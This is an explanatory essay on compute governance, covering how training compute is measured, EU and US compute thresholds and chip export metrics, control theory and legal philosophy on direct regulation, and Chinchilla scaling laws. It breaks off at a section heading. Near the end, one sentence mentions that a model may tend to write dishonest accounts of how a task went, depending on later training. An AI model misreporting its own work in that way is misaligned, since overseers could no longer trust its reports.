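# Compute governance as a control on how AI systems are trained

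## Computing power, training runs and the rules that refer to them

Compute governance is the use of rules about computing power to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. In this field, "compute" means both the specialised chips that fill large data centres and the arithmetic those chips perform. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and American and European lawmakers have since written amounts of computation into their rules for AI developers. Some researchers propose going further by monitoring data centres or capping how much computation anyone may put into a model. These measures affect the training of a model in very different ways, and the differences are hard to understand without knowing roughly what training involves.

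### What a training run uses compute for

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called an architecture. In training, a program feeds the model text in small units called tokens (words or fragments of words). The model predicts the next token (the forward pass), and the program measures the error, calculates how to change each parameter to reduce it (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly. A training run is one continuous period of this process on a cluster of chips. For the largest models, a run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

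Developers train models in stages. The Chinese company Xiaomi gives unusually full figures for a current model family in its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). In pre-training, the first large run on general data, the bigger model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, of which the first 27 trillion were text and the last 3 trillion mixed in images, video and audio. A "mid-training" stage followed, with many examples of software agents carrying out tasks. After a short round of training on worked examples, Xiaomi moved to reinforcement learning.

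Reinforcement learning uses compute differently from training a model to predict a fixed text. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the update makes the better attempts more likely. At each step, Xiaomi generated 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts totaling 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. The whole stage cost $2.6 million for the larger model, whose score on a software-engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the stage. Generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, grading them for 12.7%, and updating the weights for 43.5%.

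Post-training, in the loose sense, is everything from mid-training onward, and until recently it took little compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute as a rule, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The best share for reinforcement learning may be much higher. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a joint scaling law to pre-training and reinforcement learning and used it to compare hundreds of ways of splitting a fixed compute budget. The optimal share was roughly 20% for a model of 50 million parameters and 28%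 for one of 680 million. The share rose with model size, but these models are too small to show how a frontier laboratory should divide its compute.

Inference is the use of a finished model, which involves only forward passes and doesn't change the weights. A single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but serving millions of users takes far more. By 2024 inference took most of the world's AI compute, according to estimates that ranged from 60% of machine-learning energy at Google to 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. The distinction between inference and training has since blurred because models use inference to generate their attempts during reinforcement learning, so chips producing text may be used either to serve customers or to train a model.

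### Totals, rates and TPP

Two measures of compute look almost the same in print. FLOP, for floating-point operations, is a total: the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. FLOP/s is a rate: the number a chip or cluster can perform each second. The relation is that of distance to speed. Heim and Koessler give the simplest case. An Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week performs

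312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

That is the theoretical peak. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips, and the European Commission (2025) assumes 50% utilisation in the worked examples in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would take between ten and eleven weeks to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, and 1,000 would take about two years. The total alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the cluster or the length of the run.

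Anyone who knows the chips, the hours and the utilisation can work out the total this way. The other route goes through the model:

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two passes. Going forward, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token; going backward costs about twice as much. One of the Commission's examples is a model of 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens: 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For a sense of scale, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model of one billion parameters trained on a large dataset.

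The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models now use a mixture of experts instead, which sends each token through a small part of the network. Xiaomi's bigger model has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. The estimate for pre-training is about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if N counts only the active parameters, and 1.8 × 10²⁶, about 24 times as much, if it counts all of them. The active count is the right one, since idle parameters do no arithmetic. The choice matters legally because the lower figure is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while the higher one exceeds both that and the 10²⁶ threshold that a US executive order adopted in 2023.

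The lower estimate also gives a rough idea of how much reinforcement learning has grown. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, which would put this pre-training run at about $5 million. Xiaomi reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning, about half as much. Because this compares a 2024 rental price with a company's own accounts, the ratio is reliable only to within an order of magnitude, but it is still well above 1%.

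Which computation counts toward the total is partly a matter of convention. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that the known scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning uses little compute, and that downstream developers fine-tune too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. The argument that fine-tuning uses little compute is much weaker now. The Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. The total excludes failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of any "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned to imitate. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%.

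Export controls need a measure of the chip that doesn't depend on what anyone later runs on it. The United States uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its successor, the H100, reaches 989 trillion, for a TPP of about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) introduced TPP after exporters complained that its previous metric depended on the word "operations", which the rule had left undefined.

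TPP is a kind of rate and doesn't include how long a chip runs, so it cannot describe a training run. It applies to one chip, but export licence applicants must also state the total for all the chips in a shipment, according to a copy of the current regulations on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade rules. TPP also adjusts for precision, whereas under EU law the Commission counts every operation equally, however short the numbers. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on a chip that then runs twice as fast will therefore reach a FLOP threshold in half the time, even though the chip's TPP is unchanged.

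### Why policymakers chose compute

Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them, and a regulator could in principle start with any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for starting with compute, and begins with its importance. The compute behind notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months, while the computation that a dollar could buy doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by spending more, which they would be unlikely to have done if more compute had not reliably produced better models.

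They then argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients, because of four properties.

Large computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needed permits and a grid connection.

Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Capacity occupied by one job is also unavailable to any other. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because a published file can spread widely within hours. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

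Compute is also quantifiable, unlike the talent of a research team. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth.

Finally, computing power comes from a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. These market shares date from the early 2020s and could change.

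Sastry and colleagues rate the ingredients, and the finished model, against each property:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

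The ratings are judgements made by people who had an interest in the subject. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' summary for general readers, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, points out that several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI and says that suspicion for that reason is healthy.

The case for acting before a model is finished is that copies of a finished model can run on modest hardware almost anywhere, and thieves or rival states can run stolen copies beyond the reach of any fine. Large-scale training is much harder to hide. But this argument does not cover every dangerous model. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, needed fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) concede in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a rule strict enough to catch a harmful model of that size would also catch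 a great many harmless ones.

A more important gap in the case here is that all four properties belong to hardware, and a training run, which is something people do with hardware, does not automatically share them. An inspector could count every chip in a building without learning whether a training run was under way. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are inside it, or whether the machines are doing AI work at all. They also distinguish measuring a cluster's capacity from measuring the compute used to train a particular model, and note that the second measurement had no settled standard.

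### Three uses and four kinds of rule

Sastry and colleagues identify three ways governments could use compute to govern AI. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Cloud companies could report their largest customers, or an international registry could record where AI chips go. Allocation means changing who gets compute and for what. Governments could provide public computing for universities, subsidise research on defences against misuse, or perhaps hold a reserve of chips large enough to speed up or slow down the whole field. Enforcement means responding when somebody breaks a rule. The proposals here are more speculative. One is to make chips that can connect at high speed to only a small number of others, which would limit the size of any cluster built from them. Another is to use cryptographic locks that would prevent a large run from starting until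 several parties agreed to it. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable, and they offer them as illustrations.

The laws and proposals fall into four kinds. A threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model; developers may exceed it. An access limit restricts who may buy, hold or rent chips, and export controls are the main example. Monitoring gives an outside party information about chips or how they are being used, through methods ranging from identity checks on cloud customers to measurements inside a data centre. A cap is an amount of compute that nobody may exceed.

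The four kinds of rule apply to different things. A threshold applies to a total amount of computing power, which the developer usually calculates itself. An access limit applies to a sale or rental contract, often months before any training run begins, and doesn't affect chips the buyer already owns. Monitoring may cover a run while it is happening, but it need not change the run. A cap forbids training beyond a set quantity, provided that somebody can measure the quantity and stop the run in time. Advocates and critics both tend to describe all four as ways of controlling AI development, but the question is which of them govern training itself and which govern only the people who do it.

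## What it means to control a process rather than advise on it

Many things, such as electricity prices and investor sentiment, influence how a company trains its models, but few people would say that they control the training. Engineers use "control" in a stricter sense, which comes from machines that hold some quantity steady. Most of that sense also applies to government rules. The main difference is that a company, unlike a heater responding to a thermostat, can decide whether to obey.

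### A target, a measurement and a correction

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a general account of regulation in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), using a water bath with a thermostat as one example. The goal is to keep the water within a temperature range, say between 36 and 37°C, when draughts, cold objects and added cold water tend to push it out of that range. In an ordinary thermostat, a sensor reads the temperature, a switch compares the reading with the target, and a heater comes on if the water is too cold. The heater changes the temperature and therefore the next reading, and the cycle repeats until the water is back in range. Engineers call this loop feedback. An autopilot controls an aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll in much the same way, against gusts, uneven engine thrust and passengers moving about.

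Ashby judged a regulator by how little outside disturbances show up in the record of what it regulates. If a buyer tests two water baths for a day under similar conditions, the better one has the flatter temperature trace, from which the buyer cannot tell when anything cold went in. By this demanding test, a government controls the size of AI training runs only if they stay within its limits while chips become cheaper, investors bring more money and competitors release better models. If sizes follow those pressures instead, the government does not control them, even if companies file many reports.

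Some regulators need no sensor. A tortoise's shell dulls bites and blows of every kind without detecting them, but a fencer without armour must watch each thrust for the information needed to parry it.

Ashby also distinguishes the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, who keeps the outcome on it. A controller whose regulator is perfect and obedient has complete control of the outcome whatever disturbances arise, but one whose regulator is poor or disobedient has little control. In a training run, the developer is already the regulator. Its software measures the model's error and corrects the weights, and its engineers decide how large the run will be and when it stops. A government that wants to control the run can install its own machinery to act on it or, as nearly all law does, try to become the controller whom the developer obeys.

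Direct control of training therefore means setting or limiting a variable of training, measuring it, and being able to correct deviations. An agency has to measure the variable to know when to act, and it needs a means of correction to respond when a run passes its limit. Advice, information and higher prices may change what developers do, sometimes greatly, but on their own they lack at least one of these parts.

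### What a regulator with one instrument can do

Ashby treated regulation as a game to work out how much a regulator can achieve. A disturbance first fixes a row of a table. The regulator sees the disturbance and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
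| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

If the regulator wants outcome *a*, it can always get it by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it has only α, the outcomes are *b*, *a* and *c*, which are as varied as the disturbances, so the regulator has achieved nothing. With α and β, it can get *a* in two of the three cases, but disturbance 3 still leads to a different outcome.

The general result holds for any table in which no column contains the same outcome twice. If there are *r* possible disturbances and *c* possible responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. Nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

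V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses),

where V, the "variety", is the logarithm of the number of distinct possibilities. This is the law of requisite variety. It is a theorem about tables and sets only a lower bound, so a regulator with plenty of responses may still choose badly.

The condition about columns matters a great deal for simple rules. A height barrier at a car park entrance has one response to every vehicle, yet it keeps out lorries, buses and removal vans equally well, because they are all too tall and their other differences do not matter. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for such cases by subtracting another constant from the right-hand side to represent the variety that passive buffering absorbs.

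A government whose only instrument is a limit on total training compute can control that total under many kinds of pressure, provided that somebody measures it and enforces the limit. Bigger budgets, cheaper chips and longer runs all raise the same number. The government has much less control over what models can do, because abilities also depend on data, algorithms and training methods, and the compute limit is its only response to changes in any of them. A small specialised model such as AlphaFold 2 would stay below almost any limit.

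A regulator is also limited by how much information it receives. Ashby shows that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication, because it can respond to differences only if it learns of them. An agency that is told only the total compute used to train each model cannot treat two models with the same total differently, however much they differ in other ways.

Ashby concluded that although people commonly described Hitler's control of Germany as total, the law of requisite variety limited his own power of regulation to that of one man. He left this claim to be tested in the future. Even if it is right, a ruler can do far more when other people regulate on his behalf, and ordinary law depends on their doing so. A speed limit is one fixed number, which by itself is as rigid as the regulator that can only play α. It works as long as drivers are willing to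 supply the varied responses themselves, by watching their speedometers and easing off the pedal on hills, in traffic and in the rain.

### How rules change what people do

The engineer's three parts have close counterparts in the study of regulation. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin treat the regulation of a risk as a system of standard-setting, information-gathering and behaviour modification. These components supply the target, the measurement and the means of acting, respectively. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) identifies standard-setting with regulation "in the books" and the other two with regulation in practice.

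The three uses of compute that Sastry and colleagues identify only partly match this scheme. Visibility is a form of information-gathering, and enforcement is a form of behaviour modification. Allocation changes who has the means to train AI systems at all. Nothing in their list corresponds to standard-setting. Compute can help a government monitor training and enforce compliance with AI regulations and standards, which is how they define enforcement, but somebody else has to write those rules.

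Behaviour modification is also much less predictable than switching on a heater. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) describes three ways organisations might respond when outsiders demand change. They might comply, or, at the other extreme, be so closed in their habits of thought that no outsider can control them directly, or they might retreat in stages, defending their old ways until the pressure becomes too great. Three of the six British risk regulation systems in the study had faced substantial pressure to become more open, and their responses fitted a mixture of closure and staged retreat, with much of the effort going into avoiding blame. For instance, after a 1997 law required the police to record the names and addresses of child sex offenders, police, probation and welfare agencies shared more information and adopted written checklists for assessing risk.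 Many interviewees noted that the checklists would also protect officials if a registered offender reoffended. The study concerned demands for openness, mostly on public bodies, so it is only indirect evidence about technology companies. Still, it gives some reason to expect that a compute rule will first change a developer's procedures and records, and will change its training runs only later, if at all.

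The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that fear of punishment only partly explains why people obey rules. A gunman can force his victim to hand over money, but the victim has no obligation to do so. EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* explains that rules of obligation set standards of conduct and justify sanctions against those who breach them. People who accept such a rule treat it as a reason to act. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with a red traffic light. A complete outsider could learn to see the light as a sign that cars are about to stop, just as dark clouds are a sign of rain. A better-informed outsider would see it as a signal telling drivers to stop. A driver who accepts the rules of the road treats the light as a reason to stop, even when nobody else is around.

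Hart at first tied rules closely to shared practices, and his critics replied that one can exist without the other. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* gives the example of people standing back from the kerb before they cross a busy road, which is a general practice but not a rule. Similarly, if AI companies all kept their training runs below a certain size because larger ones cost too much, that would be a shared practice but not a rule, and it would end when prices fell.

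Law is also only one of the four constraints on people's behaviour that Lessig (2006) lists in *Code 2.0*: law works through the threat of punishment, social norms through stigma, markets through price, and architecture, meaning the built world in general, including software, through physical burdens. A government that wants more people to wear seat belts could make it an offence not to wear one, pay for campaigns that make not wearing one shameful, subsidise insurers that charge belt-wearers less, or require cars that will not start until the belt is fastened.

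Lessig uses "direct" differently from engineers. He calls the law that tells people to wear seat belts "direct" and the law that changes the car "indirect", because he counts the steps from the lawmaker to the person. In engineering, control is more direct when less stands between the rule and the variable, so a car that will not start until the belt is fastened is a more direct control than a law telling people to wear one. Lessig's earlier essay *The Constitution of Code* (1997) comes closer to the engineering sense. It argues that law and norms work "mediately", through the threat of a later sanction, while nature and computer code work "immediately", as a brick wall blocks the view without any threat of a penalty.

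Mayer-Schonberger (2008) criticises the four constraints in *Demystifying Lessig*, objecting that the emphasis on markets makes social problems look like collections of isolated choices and draws attention to outcomes at the expense of process. The objection has some force for AI training, because Lessig draws the regulated party as a single dot, whereas a developer is an organisation capable of the staged retreat that Hood and Rothstein describe.

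Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, arranges the technologies that regulators use on a spectrum from soft to hard. At the soft end, technology supports a rule. Surveillance, for example, makes the authorities more likely to catch offenders, but people can still offend. At the hard end, what he calls technological management limits in advance what people can do in practice, whatever their options on paper. After a drone closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018, the British government announced new police powers and a wider no-fly zone. Other people wanted a device that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport.

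Legislators do not always want the strictest controls, even when they would work. The US Department of Transportation estimated that a seat-belt interlock, which immobilises the car until the belt is on, would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Congress turned against it in 1974. According to the historians Brownsword cites, many members in the debate regarded the car as a private space.

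These accounts make it possible to separate five instruments that discussions of AI policy often run together:

| Instrument | How it works | What follows deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Somebody offers advice | No penalty |
| Social norm | A community expects certain conduct | Disapproval or exclusion |
| Legal duty | The law requires or forbids an act | Punishment, if the authorities find out |
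| Licence | The law forbids an activity until an authority permits it | Loss of permission; punishment for acting without it |
| Physical limit | A device or structure makes the act impossible or much harder | The act fails, unless somebody defeats the limit |

A licensing requirement is a kind of legal duty that lets an authority examine a project before it begins and withdraw the licence if the project goes wrong. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, which Brownsword describes as a response to the arrival of in vitro fertilisation, set up a licensing system for research on human embryos. A laboratory could still break the law and do the research without a licence.

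### A speed limit, a camera and a limited engine

A road with a limit of 50 km/h shows how these instruments differ. Suppose first that there is only a sign. The law sets the target, but the driver measures and corrects the speed. A driver who accepts the rule in Hart's sense will keep to 50 even on an empty road. One who doesn't will weigh the time saved against the expected penalty. If the fine is €100 and the police catch one speeding trip in a thousand, the expected penalty is 10 cents a trip.

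Adding a camera that catches nine speeders out of ten raises the expected penalty to €90, which is 900 times as much as before. The rule and the fine have not changed, so the whole increase comes from better measurement. Many more drivers will slow down, but they can still choose to speed, and the camera measures their speed at only one point on the road. The fine arrives by post some days later, so it can only influence later journeys.

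A speed bump, one of Lessig's examples, works immediately and needs no police. It also slows ambulances, because it affects every vehicle the same way.

The last case is a car with a speed limiter. A sensor reads the speed, a controller compares it with the limit of 50, and the system cuts the fuel or applies the brakes. The whole feedback loop is inside the car, and correction takes a fraction of a second. In 2019 Brownsword pointed to an EU proposal to fit all new cars with devices that would ensure compliance with speed limits, as an example of technological management. A car with a very weak engine and no sensor might also be unable to exceed 50 on a flat road, but going down a steep hill it could reach 60, and nothing in the car would respond.

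Even a perfect limiter controls only speed. It doesn't stop someone from driving drunk, and if its maximum is fixed at 50, it will allow 50 outside a school where the limit is 30. It also has to stay connected. For a time the US government required automatic seat belts in new cars, and some people disabled them. Lessig writes that the government could have punished this but judged that doing so would be too politically damaging. A physical limit therefore often needs a law against tampering and somebody to inspect the device.

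Suppose a country forbids training runs above a certain size, but none of its agencies has the staff or the access to measure them. The law is binding, and on Hart's account it gives developers a reason to comply, which some of them will. But the government can't tell when a run exceeds the limit, so it can't use the law to correct violations. The developers who obey are likely to be the careful ones, so the law will have the least effect on the companies that most worried legislators. A rule can therefore be binding without controlling the process it covers, and a voluntary recommendation that every developer follows could hold the size of runs steadier than this law does.

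A few violations do not show that a rule has failed. An article in *Risk&Regulation* (2006), a magazine from the London School of Economics, observes that regulation has to deal with failure, as any control system does. A thermostat turns on the heat only after the water has cooled slightly. Control depends on somebody noticing a deviation and being able to correct it before it does much harm.

### Whether any law can be direct

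One objection to the idea of direct legal control is that a statute exerts no physical force on a chip. It changes a training run only if a developer decides to obey it, or if an official, a chip maker or a data centre operator decides to act on it. Similarly, a law that requires speed limiters in cars only moves the decision from the driver to the manufacturer. Hart's account seems to support the objection, since it describes rules as reasons, and reasons work only through people who respond to them. If the objection is right, "direct" legal control is a contradiction in terms, and a government can at most persuade or threaten.

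The objection is right that every law depends on somebody's choice, but some laws depend on far more choice than others. A speed limit depends on millions of drivers deciding well on every journey, while a requirement to fit speed limiters depends on a few manufacturers deciding once, with an inspector at the factory. Laws also differ in how tempting they are to disobey and in how soon anyone can correct a violation. Physical limits leave some choice too, since some owners disabled their seat belts, and Lessig treats both law and code as ways of discouraging deviation. Directness is therefore a matter of degree, and the test of the two water baths offers a way to estimate it by asking how much the variable still moves in response to outside pressure once the rule is in place.

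Brownsword would resist part of this reply. He sees a difference in kind between instruments that prescribe what people ought to do and those, at the hard end of the range, that determine what people can do. He is surely right about the driver, who makes no decision about obeying when the speed limiter works. But the government still has to deal with manufacturers, mechanics and inspectors, all of whom can choose not to comply. The two views are compatible if we specify whose choice we mean.

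More direct control is not always better. A driver who is free to break the speed limit can do so to get an injured passenger to hospital, a case the designers of a speed limiter may not have provided for. In Ashby's terms, removing the driver's choice also removes some of the variety available for dealing with unforeseen disturbances.

### Five questions about any compute rule

The definition of direct control leads to five questions to ask about a threshold, an access limit, a monitoring scheme or a cap.

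1. Which variable of training does the rule act on? It might be the total number of operations, the number of chips, the place or the date. A rule can hold its own variable steady and still miss the thing that lawmakers care about, as a limiter does with drunk driving, and under Goodhart's law a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to manipulate it.

2. Does the rule act before, during or after the run? Before a run, a government can prevent it but knows little about it. During the run, there is something to observe and still time to stop. Afterwards the model exists, and what remains is to punish the developer or restrict what it does with the result.

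3. Does compliance depend on the developer's choice? If it does, the incentives and habits of that developer matter a great deal. If it doesn't, the choice has usually passed to somebody else, such as a chip supplier or a customs officer, whose incentives matter instead.

4. Who measures? The answer may be the developer, a supplier, an agency or a device, and precision matters as well as honesty. With the 30% margin that the European Commission allows, a run that really took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could appear in a developer's estimate as 8.4 × 10²⁴, which is on the other side of the EU's threshold.

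5. What can be done about deviation? An agency might be able to halt the run, cut off the supply of chips, forbid the release of the model or impose a fine, or it might have no power at all. Speed matters too, because a large run lasts weeks or months, and an investigation that takes a year cannot correct it.

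## Which parts of training a compute rule can reach

A compute rule acts on the decisions that determine how much computing power a training run uses, such as the size of the model, the amount of training text, and how many chips are used and for how long. The developer also decides what the text contains, what order it comes in, which tasks the model is later trained on, and what counts as success. The developer can change these freely without changing the total computing power used.

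### Two meanings of "training dynamics"

In the narrow sense, training dynamics are the changes in one model during one run, as its error falls, skills appear, and habits strengthen or fade. In the broad sense, they are changes over the years in the size, timing, place and method of training runs. The rapid growth in training compute since 2010 is a change in the broad sense.

A compute rule can limit the size of training runs without controlling how developers train their models. A cap might hold run size constant for a decade while developers completely changed their training methods. A developer could also rewrite its grading software overnight and get a very different model from a run of the same size in the same building.

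Within a training run, a limit on compute mainly affects how many updates the model receives before training stops. Developers usually shrink the updates as the run proceeds, on a schedule matched to its planned length. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the actual run left the model noticeably worse. If an authority halted a run halfway, the developer would therefore have a worse model than if it had planned to use half the compute from the start.

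### What a limit on compute holds down

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind note that a developer often knows in advance how many chips it has and how long it wants to use them, which fixes its compute budget. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so the budget limits model size and data together. With 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could train 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, or a trillion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens. The developer of a mixture-of-experts model can also add parameters without using more compute, as long as the number used for each token stays the same.

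Compute rules can also constrain how long a training run lasts. If a rule limits the number of chips, a run that needs a given amount of compute will take at least a certain time. A limit on total compute caps how long a given cluster can spend on the run.

Whether a compute rule reaches trial runs depends on the kind of rule. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to work out how to train one large model well. The European Commission's method of counting compute leaves out failed experiments, so a threshold for a single model has little effect on this kind of research. A chip shortage does affect it, because every experiment uses chip time that could have gone to the final run.

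Many other choices remain after the compute budget is fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues list the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the optimiser (the procedure that turns measured errors into updates) and the proportions of the network. They found, for example, that the AdamW optimiser produced better models than the older Adam.

### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a regular relation between the resources used to train a model and its performance, measured here by the loss, or how badly the model predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

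The 2022 study is known for its final model, Chinchilla, and for this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where L is the predicted loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the cost of having a model of limited size, and the third is the cost of training it on limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to their trial runs and published

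L = 1.69 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸.

For a fixed compute budget, a developer can look for the model size N and amount of data D that give the lowest loss. With these constants, the best N grows as compute to the power 0.45 and the best D as compute to the power 0.55. The two budgets below match the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order.

| | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
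| Best number of parameters | 117 billion | 330 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 14.3 trillion | 50.4 trillion |
| Loss that no model can avoid | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Predicted loss | 1.845 | 1.799 |

Ten times as much compute lowers the predicted loss from about 1.85 to about 1.80. The avoidable part of the loss falls by 30%, but it was already small. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 15.8% to 16.5%.

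These figures are historical and are not a forecast for current models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that the published constants fitted the data badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had substantially biased the predictions. As a result, the table gives about 120 tokens per parameter for the best model at 10²⁵ FLOP, although the original study's other two methods suggested roughly 20. Besiroglu and colleagues' new estimates of the constants agreed with those two methods.

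The ratio of about 20 has lasted better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count was used. If we use that ratio in the worked example instead, the formula still gives 1.85 and 1.80, because the loss changes little when a developer moves some way from the best split.

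The example also extrapolates far beyond the original experiments. One of the three methods used runs of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the smaller budget in the table. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on the original data and found that its predictions got worse as the compute gap between the runs used for fitting and the runs to be predicted widened.

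Chinchilla is good evidence that models trained with the same compute can differ in performance. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, and by more than 7% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. The published formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, so at that scale a better split between parameters and data lowered the loss about as much as the tenfold increase in the table.

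Developers don't always want the split with the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they deliberately train some models on far more data than the rule recommends, to get a small model that is cheap to run. Xiaomi's larger model was trained on about 700 tokens per active parameter, although the rule comes from dense models and may not apply exactly to one that uses only some of its parameters at a time. Training on this much data is a change of method if method is defined broadly enough to include training dynamics, and a regulator who saw only compute totals would have missed it.

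### From loss to skills

Heim and Koessler report that capabilities tend to improve as loss improves. This is the main reason to expect a compute rule to affect what models can do. They also call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

One reason for the difficulty is that loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, such as spotting a certain flaw in a program, and a model's probability of getting those tokens right rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss over all text falls by only 0.00045, about a hundredth of the drop between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A model can therefore become competent at something that might matter a great deal with almost no change in its overall loss. Equally, the whole drop between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶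 FLOP might come from slightly better guesses about punctuation and common phrases.

The content of the data also makes little difference to the best split of compute between model size and amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web pages and on computer code, and found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for code. A developer with a given budget would therefore scale up in almost the same way for either dataset, although a model trained only on code would have very different abilities from one trained only on web pages.

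Loss is also a poor measure of how a model tends to behave. A model can predict both honest and dishonest accounts of how a task went. Which kind it tends to write when given a task depends heavily on later training, where the developer rewards some kinds of conduct over others.

### Two runs with the same compute

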